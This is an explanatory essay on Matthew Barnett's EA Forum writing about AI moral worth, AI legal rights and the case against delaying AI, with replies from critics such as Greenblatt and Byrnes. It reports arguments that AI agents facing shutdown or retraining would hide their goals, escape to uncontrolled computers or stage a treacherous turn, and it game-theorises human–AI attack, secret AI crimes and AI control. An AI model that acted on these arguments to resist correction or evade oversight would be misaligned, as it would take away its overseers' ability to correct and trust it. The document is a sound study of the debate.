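# Matthew Barnett's EA Forum Writing on AI Rights and Impartial Values, 2024 to 2025

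## What did Matthew Barnett write, and what was he arguing against?

Matthew Barnett is an AI forecaster who has written for years on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the main public discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Members of the movement use evidence and reason to look for ways to do the most good, and many of them rank the risk that advanced AI will escape human control among the world's most important problems. In early February, Barnett (2024) asked in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running page of short posts, why so few of them had explored the case for speeding AI up. Over the next sixteen months, he argued that an impartial ethics, one that counts everyone's interests equally, offers no strong reason to prefer human control of the future to AI control. He also argued that capable AI agents should have legal rights and that slowing AI down does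 too much harm to people alive today.

Barnett came to these questions from forecasting. The 2023 posts on his Forum profile are all about AI. They cover why forecasting it matters, how to predict its progress from computing power, and how society is likely to respond. He worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In June 2025, Forum user Marcus Abramovitch commented on one of Barnett's quick takes that Barnett had spent a decade in the effective altruism movement and had been "a well known part of Epoch for a long time". In March 2020, Barnett had listed three of his moral commitments that he thought were extremely unpopular: that the natural suffering of animals is a moral catastrophe, that old age and involuntary death are humanity's chief enemy, and that farm animals deserve a very high level of compassion. Two of these themes, death from ageing and concern for minds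 that are not human, recur in most of what he later wrote about AI.

### The position he opposed

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that the reachable universe could support enormous numbers of lives for billions of years. Faster technological progress would bring that future forward slightly, but an existential catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike that ends all civilisation, would prevent it entirely. Lowering the probability of such a catastrophe therefore matters far more than reaching that future sooner. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett quoted Bostrom's summary that the utilitarian's duty to maximise expected total utility reduces to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

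Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on methods for keeping untrustworthy AIs under control, told Barnett that speeding AI up by a year would add about one part in ten billion to the cosmic resources available. If the whole future has value V, a year's delay loses V/10,000,000,000, while cutting the chance of losing everything by one percentage point gains V/100. On these figures, a cut of one point would be worth a delay of about a hundred million years.

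In *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, Barnett (2025) reconstructed the argument for delay as he had met it in conversations, articles and social media posts. According to this argument, delay gives researchers time for safety work and governments time to write rules, which lowers the probability that AIs will drive humans extinct or permanently strip them of power. Because so much is at stake, even a small reduction in that probability outweighs whatever living people lose by waiting, including medical advances that would have saved many of them.

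Barnett rightly warned that this might not be the view of most effective altruists. The argument does have defenders. In a February 2024 reply to Barnett, emre kaplan wrote that a 2 percent better chance of reaching "utopia" rather than "mediocrity" seemed far more important than getting there ten years earlier. But Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered in the same thread that relatively few effective altruists are "actual hardcore classic hedonist utilitarians". If he was right, many people who fear an AI takeover do not base their fear on the theory Barnett judged them by.

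Barnett's central reply was that an asteroid would leave the universe empty, whereas AIs that displaced humanity would carry on a civilisation of their own. Whether that would be any consolation depends on what makes a future good, and here the debate borrows several terms from moral philosophy. Longtermists regard improving the far future as a leading moral priority, because so many beings may live in it. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by its sum of well-being, whoever has it. They disagree about what well-being is. Hedonistic utilitarians look to conscious experience, to pleasure and suffering, while preference utilitarians ask how far beings get what they want. An AI that felt nothing would thus count for nothing with a hedonistic utilitarian, yet its wishes might still carry weight with a preference utilitarian. (Not with all of them, perhaps. Robi Rahman objected that preference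 utilitarians would typically count only the preferences of conscious beings, and Barnett replied that he did not know what most of them believed.)

Barnett used "unaligned AI" to mean an AI with some goals that humans do not share, though in much writing on AI risk the phrase implies hostility. He had in mind the systems that people are likely to build if they fail to solve certain technical problems. Humans are also unaligned with one another in this sense. His example was an employee who shares the employer's moral concepts but wants to spend money on quite different things.

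### The writings of February to May 2024

Barnett's argument goes back to December 2023, when he posted an imagined dialogue with an effective altruist in which he asked why it should matter morally whether a human or an AI takes his place after he dies. In his quick take of 3 February 2024, he argued that if AIs can be moral patients (beings whose interests count for their own sake) and can exist in very large numbers, then total utilitarianism seems, on some plausible assumptions, to recommend speeding up AI. A day later he added that successful alignment would mostly leave AIs serving the selfish wants of whoever was alive at the time, as shown by what people buy rather than the ideals they profess. He saw no obvious reason for a total utilitarian to prefer this outcome.

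Readers' early responses were mixed. One commenter, Arepo, generally agreed that the movement should take the matter more seriously. Another, JWS, remarked that a moral view that sounds like a film villain's monologue might deserve a second look. Two days later, JWS apologised for any hostility and called much of Barnett's work insightful and valuable.

On 8 April, Barnett published the longer essay on the moral value of unaligned AIs, which compared three outlooks. The first combines total utilitarianism with longtermism. The second, which he named "human species preservationism", puts the survival of the species above the lives of its present members. The third gives priority to people who exist now or will exist soon. He found only the second unconvincing, and it was the only one under which a long delay for the sake of alignment seemed clearly good to him. Much of his later writing develops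 this framework.

Barnett's quick take of 25 April 2024 is the best overview of his position. In it he listed five views that set him apart from most effective altruists, without defending any at length.

Barnett began with the "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to be friendly while it is weak and seizes the world by surprise once it is strong. He thought it more likely that no individual AI would ever be strong enough to do this, and that unaligned AIs would instead press for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. He compared them to genetically engineered humans, who might well become more intelligent than everyone else without trying to overthrow the government.

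Barnett also expected alignment to be "somewhat easy". He based this on dozens of hours testing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which struck him as more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even on odd thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data. He thought humans could also align AIs smarter than themselves, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Humans could assess and correct a slightly smarter AI, which could then help them do the same with the next. Greenblatt replied that the same reasoning would let GPT-2, a far weaker model, oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. He said that experiments with such chains had helped with chess puzzles but not at all with modelling the human ratings used to train ChatGPT. He allowed that a chain might work if every model in it were aligned and capable enough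 to reason carefully about what better-informed humans would want, though he doubted even that. Barnett did not respond to this objection in the thread. The objection weakens his argument about smarter AIs more than his observation about GPT-4, but that observation concerns only how one model behaved in conversation, and Barnett conceded that it did not settle the question for smarter systems.

Barnett expected society to regulate too much rather than too little, because he found it difficult to name a single technology that was clearly underregulated. Greenblatt named synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. He also named AI, because a foreign power might steal a system that could speed up AI research tenfold. He put the chance of someone building such a system that year at around 3%. Barnett asked why the biological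 fields needed more regulation.

The two remaining views are about value. Barnett held that unaligned AIs would have moral worth comparable to that of humans, because they would probably be conscious and would learn human moral concepts from human data. He was also "not fully committed to strong longtermism" and cared a great deal about people already alive, whom AI might save from disease and ageing. But he did not think he would accept a cure for ageing if it raised the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points.

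A reader can accept some of these views and reject others. Barnett's view that AIs would matter morally is an ethical judgement, while his claims about takeover, alignment and regulation are forecasts, and his preference for speed depends heavily on the forecasts. Someone who shared his ethics but thought a violent takeover likely would have good reason to want delay, if only to protect the living people he cared about.

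Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher long active in effective altruism, thanked Barnett for "holding the pole of these perspectives" and said that the movement underrated how plausible they were. He placed himself somewhere between Barnett and the people most worried about existential risk. Like Barnett, he thought a treacherous turn on a global scale was not so likely, but he thought it was still worth guarding against. Greenblatt also thanked Barnett, explaining that he did so because he had just posted counterarguments. A mirror of the Forum stored in January 2026 shows the post with 134 karma, the net score from readers' votes, which is more than any other quick take on the page. Readers give karma to contributions they find worthwhile, so the score is poor evidence that they agreed with Barnett.

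On 5 May, Barnett restated his thesis for critics of the April essay. He argued that unaligned AIs would, by default, probably produce about as much utilitarian value as humans, both by being conscious and through their effects on the world.

### The writings of December 2024 to May 2025

After the spring of 2024, Barnett's emphasis moved from the worth of AIs to their treatment. On 6 December, Barnett (2024) proposed in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that humans offer AI agents legal freedoms, such as owning property and making contracts, so that those with their own goals would have less reason to deceive or rebel. He drew on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that he had shared on the Forum in August.

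That was an argument from human self-interest. Barnett (2025) followed it with a moral case on 8 January in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, arguing that a being's entitlement to freedom depends on the kind of mind it has, not the material it runs on, and that a peaceful decline in humanity's share of power could therefore be acceptable. On 4 February, in *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, Barnett (2025) addressed effective altruists who cared about AIs but mainly wanted to protect them from harm. Barnett concluded that protection alone would be inadequate because liberty backed by law is what safeguards the well-being of capable agents, as it does for human adults.

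A week later, on 11 February, he published the essay on the standard case for delay. He argued that the case looks utilitarian but in practice rests on a preference for the human species as such. In May 2025 the list of Barnett's posts on GreaterWrong, another mirror of the Forum, showed the essay with 15 points and 56 comments, and the December post on freedom with 80 points and 22 comments.

In a quick take of 13 February 2025, Barnett looked back over these posts. He described his position as an application of ordinary utilitarian principles that happens to lead to an unpopular conclusion, and complained that critics kept confusing it with simpler views that were easier to dismiss. David Moss replied with figures from a survey of the movement, which asked whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. About 47% of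 respondents disagreed and 22.2% agreed. Among those who rated AI risk a top priority, 29.6% disagreed and 36.6% agreed. These figures don't measure support for Barnett's more contentious claim, because a respondent could expect most future value to lie in digital minds and still want humans to decide what those minds are like.

On 24 May, Barnett set out the moral theory behind these arguments. He called himself essentially a preference utilitarian and an illusionist about consciousness, meaning roughly that he thinks inner experience is not the special thing it seems to be. He accepted that, on this view, even a universe made only of paperclips could have value if beings with preferences wanted it that way. He said he was not arguing for replacing humanity, because humans and animals are currently the main beings with preferences and he cared most about theirs.

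In the last text in the series, from 31 May 2025, Barnett replied to the anger that followed when he co-founded the AI startup Mechanize. He wrote that he still considered himself an effective altruist "in the senses that matter", because he continued to support most of the movement's principles, including using evidence and not discriminating by species.

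## Would a future shaped by AI values be worse than one shaped by human values?

Barnett argued that nobody had given total utilitarians good grounds for thinking a future shaped by AI values would be worse. He accepted Bostrom's reasoning about astronomical waste for disasters that would stop anyone from settling the universe. But in February 2024 he argued that if AI safety research mainly changes the values of whoever does the settling, defenders of that research also need to argue that settlers with human values would do more good with the same resources.

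### Barnett's case for rough parity

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett expected the AIs that people actually build to learn from human data and absorb many human ideas about what has value, so their preferences would resemble human ones without matching them. He blamed much of the belief that a future run by unaligned AIs would be worthless on the common picture of such an AI as a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

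He also quoted a warning from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that AIs might be less like our children than like an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe to maximise profit. Barnett replied that even these AIs could be conscious and take satisfaction in reaching their goals. He thought a person's desire for a luxury watch was no worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip. The important thing in both cases would be that a being with morally relevant experiences got what it wanted.

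The weakest step in this argument is the inference from human data to humanlike goals. Barnett granted that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences. For example, a system can accurately identify what people call cruel without preferring to avoid cruelty.

The comparison also depends on how well humans would do by total utilitarian standards, and Barnett expected little of them. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from wanting children, few say they want to add conscious beings to the world. People most often create such beings to use them, for instance as meat. Some human ideals also conflict with total utilitarianism. People who want to keep land wild would refuse to cover it with datacentres, even if these could support immense numbers of conscious AIs. (Some readers will count that example against total utilitarianism rather than against humans.) Barnett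 concluded that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work was very uncertain and "plausibly approximately neutral", though he thought the work was clearly good for people now alive.

Ben Millwood, a Forum user, told Barnett that he expected humans to end factory farming and eventually do enough good to outweigh their past, whereas a typical unaligned AI might seize power for some trivial purpose and take no interest in moral philosophy. Barnett thought it was a double standard to credit humans but not AIs with a potential for good, and he pointed to genocide, war and slavery. He conceded that he would be open to seeing humans as especially valuable if he thought their values would improve greatly with enormous wealth and advanced technology, provided that AIs were less likely to improve in the same way.

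### Whose preferences would aligned AIs serve?

On 4 February 2024, Barnett listed what people expected AIs to be aligned to if all the main safety problems were solved: human values, benevolent moral values, the developers' values, the government's values, or what humanity would want if it knew more and reflected longer. He found none of these as plausible as the "primarily selfish" revealed preferences of the people alive at the time, as shown by how they spend their money. He called these preferences PSIRPEHTA.

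Barnett's main example was eating meat. People might decide after long reflection that it is wrong to hurt animals, but they feel little pressure to reflect, and meanwhile they buy meat. These preferences also change as one generation replaces another, so aligning AIs to them would mostly make a particular group of people rich rather than preserve a lasting set of human values. Barnett liked that prospect only to the extent that he, his family and his friends belonged to the group.

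Greenblatt largely agreed that the result would resemble giving existing people vast wealth, but he disagreed about what they would do with it. He suggested that billionaires may spend about 10% of their income on altruism, and guessed that under human control 10 to 20% of all resources would be spent well. Barnett replied that the other 90% could do harm, since today's mostly selfish spending has built huge factory farms and people spend only a little on reducing the suffering inside them.

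Greenblatt expected such side effects to matter less as technology improves, because the cheapest way to make meat would eventually involve no animals that suffer. He also thought a rich person's large boat does little good or harm compared with the same money spent altruistically. Another commenter, MichaelStJules, told Barnett that the line between selfish and moral preferences is less sharp than Barnett had suggested. People's moral views influence companies through boycotts, laws and campaigns, and many companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs although few shoppers choose them.

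Barnett's evidence is about how people spend ordinary incomes, and Greenblatt's is about a few very rich people. Neither is strong evidence of how anyone would use the resources of a galaxy. Still, Greenblatt's argument requires only that people spend a modest share of their resources altruistically, provided that this spending produces far more value than the rest.

### Careful reflection or self-interest?

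They discussed that proviso on 5 May 2024. Barnett began with the argument he thought his critics were making, which concerns "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible. If only people with utilitarian aims would make hedonium, and if humans have slight utilitarian leanings while unaligned AIs have none, then nearly everything of value could be lost if humans lose control to AIs.

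He answered that self-interest would produce most of the value. Conscious beings want themselves, their friends and their families to be happy. With advanced technology, they would pursue this as intensely as any utilitarian would pursue making hedonium, and they would far outnumber the utilitarians. He added that humans are only weakly utilitarian, so AIs could easily become more utilitarian than they are. For example, companies already select AIs for being nice and helpful to users.

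Greenblatt replied from a different view of where value comes from. He expected perhaps half of all computing resources to be used after one or more agents had thought carefully and fairly wisely about what would be best. He argued that beings who live a very long time and make themselves smarter would have every opportunity to reflect like this, and that those who never did would probably not care much about owning vast resources.

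He thought nearly all the value would come from this half. Selfish people mostly buy goods that raise their status, and he found it hard to imagine them running 10^50 happy minds. He told Barnett that human thoughtlessness was no reason to prefer AIs, since he expected AIs to be about as thoughtless.

Greenblatt expected reflection to lead humans and AIs to different conclusions. He shares many intuitions with other people and expected them to agree with him to a fair degree after careful thought. He was more pessimistic about AIs that had seized control. They might pursue something close to whatever their training had rewarded, and behave more like an extremely powerful corporation than like humanity's children. Training can also shape an AI's values more strongly than evolution shaped human ones, because evolution had to work through the genome, which holds limited information. His comparison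 assumed that alignment had already failed, which is a reason to expect less human influence on these AIs' values.

He put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose that humans who reflect spend resources a third as well as he would, and AIs that reflect spend them a ninth as well. Since he expected half of resources to be spent reflectively in either case, the value of each future, as a share of what he could achieve with everything, is:

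- Under human control: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
- Under AI control: 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18

By this estimate, the human future is three times as good. The half cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the third and the ninth, which are guesses. Greenblatt added that if he became more pessimistic about humans and lowered their figure to 1/10, he might lower the AIs' figure to 1/100. The human future would then be ten times as good, though the difference between the two futures would shrink from about 11% of the possible value to 4.5%.

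Barnett did not answer in the thread, but his post of the same day conflicts with two of the inputs. He expected self-interested minds to create most of the happiness, so he would not accept that the unreflective half is worth next to nothing. If that half were worth as much per unit as Greenblatt's own spending, whoever was in control, the totals would become 2/3 and 5/9, and the human future would be only 1.2 times as good as the AI one. Barnett also did not see why AIs should score a third as well as humans, given that they would learn human moral concepts and might be more altruistic. The measure itself is also open to challenge, since it rates every future by how closely it matches Greenblatt's values.

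In another comment, Greenblatt asked Barnett to imagine one misaligned AI that controls everything and cares somewhat about its own happiness. If it wanted happiness only for itself, most of the resources would go to waste. If it decided that good experiences matter whoever has them, it would have reached something like utilitarianism by another route. This is a serious difficulty for the argument from self-interest if one AI or a few hold power, but a lesser one in the world Barnett expected, where millions of AIs compete and each has its own happiness to pursue. The dispute about value therefore depends partly on how many AIs will hold power.

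### The charge of bias towards humans

Barnett suspected that partiality to the human species explained much of the resistance to his view. In February 2024 he ran a Twitter poll asking whether people would accept immigrants through a portal from another universe. All the immigrants were biological and about as intelligent as humans. One society closely resembled ours. The members of another looked and acted like humans but cared only about their own families, and the members of the last cared only about making paperclips. Barnett reported that in the preliminary results his followers, mostly effective altruists, were much happier to admit the society that resembled ours. He saw no defensible reason for this choice except partiality towards humanity.

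Greenblatt thought the poll missed the point and proposed different cases. He imagined humans whose genes made them want paperclips above all else, permanently and however long they reflected. He also imagined aliens very unlike us but with something like our concepts of morality, happiness and altruism, which they took about as seriously as we do. He would be almost as happy to admit the aliens as to admit ordinary humans, but quite unhappy to admit the human paperclip maximisers. He would prefer the aliens to humans if they were considerably more altruistic.

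Barnett replied that by partiality he also meant an irrational belief that humans, or evolved beings generally, are unusually thoughtful or ethical. In his example, someone who wanted AI aligned to a group of friends because they considered the friends unusually thoughtful would be partial to those friends. Greenblatt answered that in that case the poll was not evidence of bias, because anyone can defend preferring human control to literal paperclip maximisation. Barnett said they seemed to be talking past each other and took a break from replying.

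Greenblatt made the stronger case in this exchange. Someone who ranks thoughtful aliens above some humans is not simply attached to the human species. Barnett's wider definition makes the charge depend on whether AIs would be less ethical, which is the question in dispute. But Greenblatt didn't settle that question either. He agreed that it was "underinvestigated", and when Barnett asked for the reasons to expect human control to be better, he said only that he had been encouraging someone else to write about them.

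Barnett later took the charge of bias further. In a Forum comment written after he had co-founded Mechanize, he compared modern humans to hunter-gatherers facing the spread of farming. A tribe might have seen farming as a threat to everything that mattered because it knew no other way of life. He thought that treating the human species as everything that matters would one day look just as narrow. The comparison is a good reminder that people can mistake the end of their own world for the end of all value, but it is poor evidence about AI values because the farmers were human too, with human feelings and attachments.

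### Would the AIs be conscious?

In December 2023, a commenter with the username peterbarnett objected that AIs might have no morally relevant experience. His best guess was that if they replaced humans, the universe would be "morally empty". Matthew Barnett thought this unlikely. He also cared more about whether the AIs in charge valued sentience than about whether they were sentient themselves, since they would decide what other minds existed.

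His main argument was that consciousness does not seem to be rare. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he cited octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived before the Cambrian explosion, some 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness probably arose more than once, in brains with very little shared structure. He added that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information and give little weight to anything unique to biology. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious, roughly speaking, when it is available throughout the mind.

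In January 2025, Barnett argued that acting intelligently in the real world takes perception and long-term planning, and that these abilities seem sufficient for many morally relevant forms of consciousness. This is a functionalist view, on which a mind is conscious because of what it does, not what it is made of. The octopus partly supports this view because it suggests that consciousness does not need a human kind of brain. But an octopus is still a living animal with neurons, so the example cannot rule out that biology is necessary.

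Even a conscious AI might not be happy. Isaac Dunn, another commenter, told Barnett that misaligned AIs might have fairly arbitrary values and not care about their own welfare. Ozzie Gooen thought AIs built as tools would probably produce far less experience from the same resources than a system designed for well-being, so most future well-being might exist in neither humans nor working AIs. Both objections question whether conscious AIs would make the future good, without disputing functionalism.

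The problem of consciousness matters less to a preference utilitarian, and Barnett leaned towards that theory. But this answer can help persuade only readers who already accept preference utilitarianism. In his quick take of 13 February 2025, *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he hoped that effective altruists who accepted functionalism or preference utilitarianism would come to see the merits of his position.

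David Moss's survey figures suggest that some respondents were open to part of Barnett's argument. Those who put AI risk first leaned towards the view that most future value lies in digital minds, and the most engaged members were almost evenly split, with 33.6% against and 32.7% in favour. Moss concluded that these groups were "not so hostile to digital minds", though the survey question was not about who should be in control.

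### Does the view make human extinction acceptable?

David Mathers thought that Barnett's posts exposed real weak points in widely held ideas, but that they slid between very different claims. He found it reasonable to say that harm to humanlike AIs matters as much as harm to humans, or that AI will probably do living people more good than harm. He was alarmed by a further idea he detected in the posts, that human extinction might be fine if the AIs that followed produced more utility. He called this "basically a sort of Nazi-style view", though he did not think Barnett meant to endorse it. He said that if classical utilitarianism implied this view, that was a reason to reject the theory.

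Barnett replied that the death of every human would be "a devastating tragedy", with eight billion lives lost, and that he did not want himself, Mathers or anyone else to be forcibly replaced by an AI. In *A reflection on the posts I have written* and the exchange below it, he claimed only that extinction by AI would not destroy all the value the universe could ever hold, because a civilisation of AIs could still flourish. He therefore rejected the idea that a tiny reduction in the risk is worth any sacrifice by living people, however large.

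The misreading had some basis. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* states that if unaligned AIs turned resources into utility more efficiently than humans, utilitarianism might favour creating them even if this led to human extinction. Barnett was describing what a theory implies, and he avoids the conclusion Mathers feared because he gives extra weight to people who already exist. A reader who accepted only his impartial argument would find that conclusion harder to avoid.

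### Preference utilitarianism and the far future

Barnett set out his moral theory on 24 May 2025, saying that he cared about the complexity of a mind, not the content of its preferences. Under this theory, an AI that could plan far ahead and pursue open-ended goals would count morally, even if those goals looked meaningless to humans. This might seem to imply that he should not mind who inherits the universe, as long as someone gets what they want.

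Greenblatt told Barnett that it does not follow, because even under preference utilitarianism the value of possible futures could vary by many orders of magnitude. An AI that wanted only paperclips might build other AIs to help it and keep them enslaved, leaving their wishes unmet. If every AI wanted to make as many copies of itself as possible, most would end up with barely enough resources to keep running and would never get to copy themselves, so a universe full of minds would be full of frustrated ones. There might also be very few minds at all, if systems no smarter than a honeybee could do nearly all the work of making paperclips. And if the universe is vast enough to hold many other civilisations, some of them may have wishes about what happens here, which a paperclip maximiser would ignore. Greenblatt guessed that preference utilitarianism favoured human control, though this was not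 immediately obvious to him.

Barnett did not dispute these examples. On 26 May he agreed that futures could differ enormously in value, but he thought people were too uncertain about the far future for such differences to guide most ordinary decisions. Similarly, he would go on being kind to people even if some elaborate argument showed that rudeness leads to a better world in the very long run, because he can see the good that kindness does. Barnett said his practical reason for speeding up AI was that general-purpose technology improves people's lives. He mentioned preference utilitarianism mainly to explain why he did not value preserving the species beyond the individuals now alive.

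This retreats considerably from the claim that unaligned AIs would probably produce about as much value as humans. Someone who cannot tell which future is better has a reason to decide on other grounds, but no reason to call the two roughly equal. Greenblatt thought that ignoring very uncertain long-run effects "isn't a crazy perspective", though he did not share it.

Barnett had already appealed to uncertainty in February 2024, when he suggested that the effects of most present actions fade over the long run and asked his critics to show why alignment work would be an exception. A commenter named Pablo answered that the generation that first builds AI able to match humans across the board seems to have much more influence over how much artificial sentience exists a trillion years later than the millionth generation will. Barnett replied that speeding up AI might also have lasting effects,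 by making a very large population more likely, and that he saw no reason to assume that only the effects of safety work would last.

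## Should AIs have legal rights, and would rights make humans safer?

Barnett's case for AI rights depends less on guesses about the far future. He makes two arguments, one from human safety and one from fairness to AIs, and a reader can accept either without the other. Trading with an AI might be safer than confining it even if it has no moral standing, and an AI that deserves freedom might still be dangerous once free.

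### The argument from safety

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett expected that within about a decade companies would deploy AI agents able to plan far ahead, and that some would have goals humans do not share. At first these agents would be too weak to take over the world, and their owners could modify them or shut them down at any time. Such an agent would have reason to hide its goals or escape to computers its owners do not control. If the law let it earn money and spend it on its own projects, it would have less reason to do either. Barnett thought the policy would have little downside if alignment proved easy, because aligned AIs could give their income to the people they were aligned with.

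Barnett (2024) shared a draft paper by Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and said it matched many of his own thoughts. The published version, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), models the problem as a game between humans and AIs of roughly human ability. The game excludes much weaker AIs, because humans can switch them off, and overwhelmingly strong ones, because they would have no need to bargain.

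Today an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company gains by shutting down or retraining an AI that pursues its own ends, and the AI gains by preventing this. In the model, each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
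| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking gets the AIs 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

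Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make AIs work for them, but would have to treat them less harshly. If this right shifts 1,500 of the payoff from humans to AIs, obedient AIs get 1,500 instead of the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500 instead of the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But this peace is fragile. The transfer must exceed 1,000 and still leave humans more than 3,000, so it can work only if a one-sided attack was worth more than 4,000 to humans before the transfer. AIs would also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

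Contracts work differently because trade makes both sides richer. In the model, a completed sale gives buyer and seller 3 each, and no sale leaves them with 1 each. Without courts, a party that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets 0, so nobody trades. With courts, a breach leaves each side with 2, so both do better by keeping their word. No court could enforce a treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the winner could destroy the court too. But courts could enforce the exchange of a vaccine formula for computing time, and thousands of similar deals. At 3 per deal, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, slightly more than the payoff from a successful surprise attack. AIs would also need property rights to keep what they earn and the right to sue people who damage them.

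One weak point of the model is that it leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 in total. Trade beats attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. They call their numbers schematic, but at any scale, an AI that discounts later gains heavily, perhaps because it expects a newer model to replace it, would have less reason to choose trade.

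Rights also make peace possible, but they don't guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, with a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and suggest that granting rights would signal that humans mean to cooperate. How much trust each side needs depends on the value of trade. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when the other side is more than about 17% likely to cooperate. If it is worth 5,001, that threshold rises to about 99.9%.

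Humans must also keep having something to sell. An AI that did every job better than people might still hire them, as a busy tax lawyer may pay an accountant to prepare her tax return. Salib and Goldstein think this trade could last a long time if AIs are short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to survive. But people do need energy, so if AIs are short of that, they would do better to seize the supply and let humans starve. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves without oversight, to improve themselves or to comprehensive privacy, because such rights could upset or conceal the balance of power.

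Barnett did not want to grant every right an AI might request, and certainly not a right to steal or kill. He wanted freedoms to expand gradually as people learned how AIs behave, with restrictions on those that proved dangerous. He also thought rights were compatible with AI control, which is research on how to stop untrustworthy AIs from doing serious harm even if they try.

### Would AIs obey the law?

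Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared the proposal to stopping burglary by handing the burglars the money. In his view, deceit arises whenever a capable agent wants something that others do not want it to have. If the law forbids AIs to own property, some will try to evade that rule. If it allows property but forbids pollution, tax evasion and stockpiling weapons, AIs that would gain from these will try to evade those rules instead. If people could build AIs with no wish to break those rules, they could equally build AIs with no wish to own property.

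Barnett answered that people also want different things and mostly live in peace. An AI of human ability that wanted paperclips would risk deactivation if it stole, but it could earn money and buy them instead. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that differing aims alone do not explain war, and that rational parties fight when bargaining fails. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than 40%.

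Byrnes replied that this does not cover harm done in secret. He imagined an AI that could double its wealth if the people mismanaging their side of a contract fell ill and died. It could release a virus, with a 40% chance of being caught. The AI could hardly ask openly for payment not to release the virus, because that would be extortion, and if people paid, another AI could make the same threat five minutes later.

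In a simplified version, an AI with wealth W ends up with 2W if nobody detects the crime and loses everything if caught. If it cares only about its average return, it expects:

0.6 × 2W + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2W

That is more than the W it keeps by obeying the law. The law deters it only if it is more likely than not to be caught. If the crime would multiply its wealth by ten, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 90%.

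Rights can strengthen the AI's incentive to be honest by giving it future income to lose. Suppose it expects lawful earnings worth F, which it loses only if caught committing a crime. With the chance of capture still at 40%, crime yields 1.2W + 0.6F on average and honesty yields W + F, so honesty is more profitable if F is more than half of W. This supports Barnett's claim that rights can reduce the incentive to commit crimes, but Byrnes was also right that they cannot replace detection.

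They also disagreed about why people obey rules. Byrnes thought nearly everyone has an innate desire to act in ways that people they respect would approve of. He argued that society copes with the perhaps 1% who lack this desire because the other 99% police them, and he saw no reason to expect police, judges or soldiers to stay honest if almost everyone were a sociopath. Barnett put more weight on cultural evolution. He argued that people adopted property and contracts because they worked, and that rational AIs facing similar problems would probably adopt similar norms. Another commenter, aogara, pointed out that companies and states are often ruthless, yet institutions restrain them fairly well. Byrnes answered that humans, who need breathable air, still run companies and states, while AIs could copy themselves and act together with identical goals.

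Byrnes expected the bargain to get worse for humans as AIs grew stronger, until AIs could offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett thought humans would by then be too unimportant to be worth attacking, just as hunter-gatherers today rarely obstruct anyone's plans. He thought stronger AIs might also protect weaker agents because they too would one day be surpassed. He believed humans could still get something like a comfortable retirement even in disappointing scenarios, but conceded that he had not fully defended this.

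Fearon's theory only partly supports Barnett here, because it also explains why rational parties sometimes fight. They may hide what they know, or be unable to promise to keep a bargain once power has shifted. Byrnes's secret virus is an example of the first problem, and the growing strength of AIs could cause the second.

### Could humans pay AIs without giving them rights?

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control with Greenblatt, joined the discussion in June 2025. He wanted companies to pay AIs for their work while guarding against theft by them, as banks do with their tellers. Barnett replied that payment means little to an AI that cannot count on keeping it. He compared the AI to a person created by aliens in a laboratory and told that anyone who admits to disobedient wishes will be frozen now and paid after being revived in the future.

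Shlegeris agreed that legal enforcement would help, but he saw it as a difference of degree, since a government could revoke an AI's rights later. He guessed that he would favour making it easier for AIs to own property. His main disagreement with Barnett was that he thought AIs were much more likely to conspire to take power.

Barnett and Shlegeris differed more sharply on ethics. Shlegeris thought it quite possible that companies would use control methods to enslave AIs. He called his work "somewhat ethically iffy", but preferred a couple of years of AI slavery to an AI takeover. Barnett objected that if safety measures can shape the future for billions of years, a precedent of slavery might last as long. Shlegeris did not expect companies to need these methods for long, though he agreed that building AIs without considering whether they were moral patients set a bad precedent.

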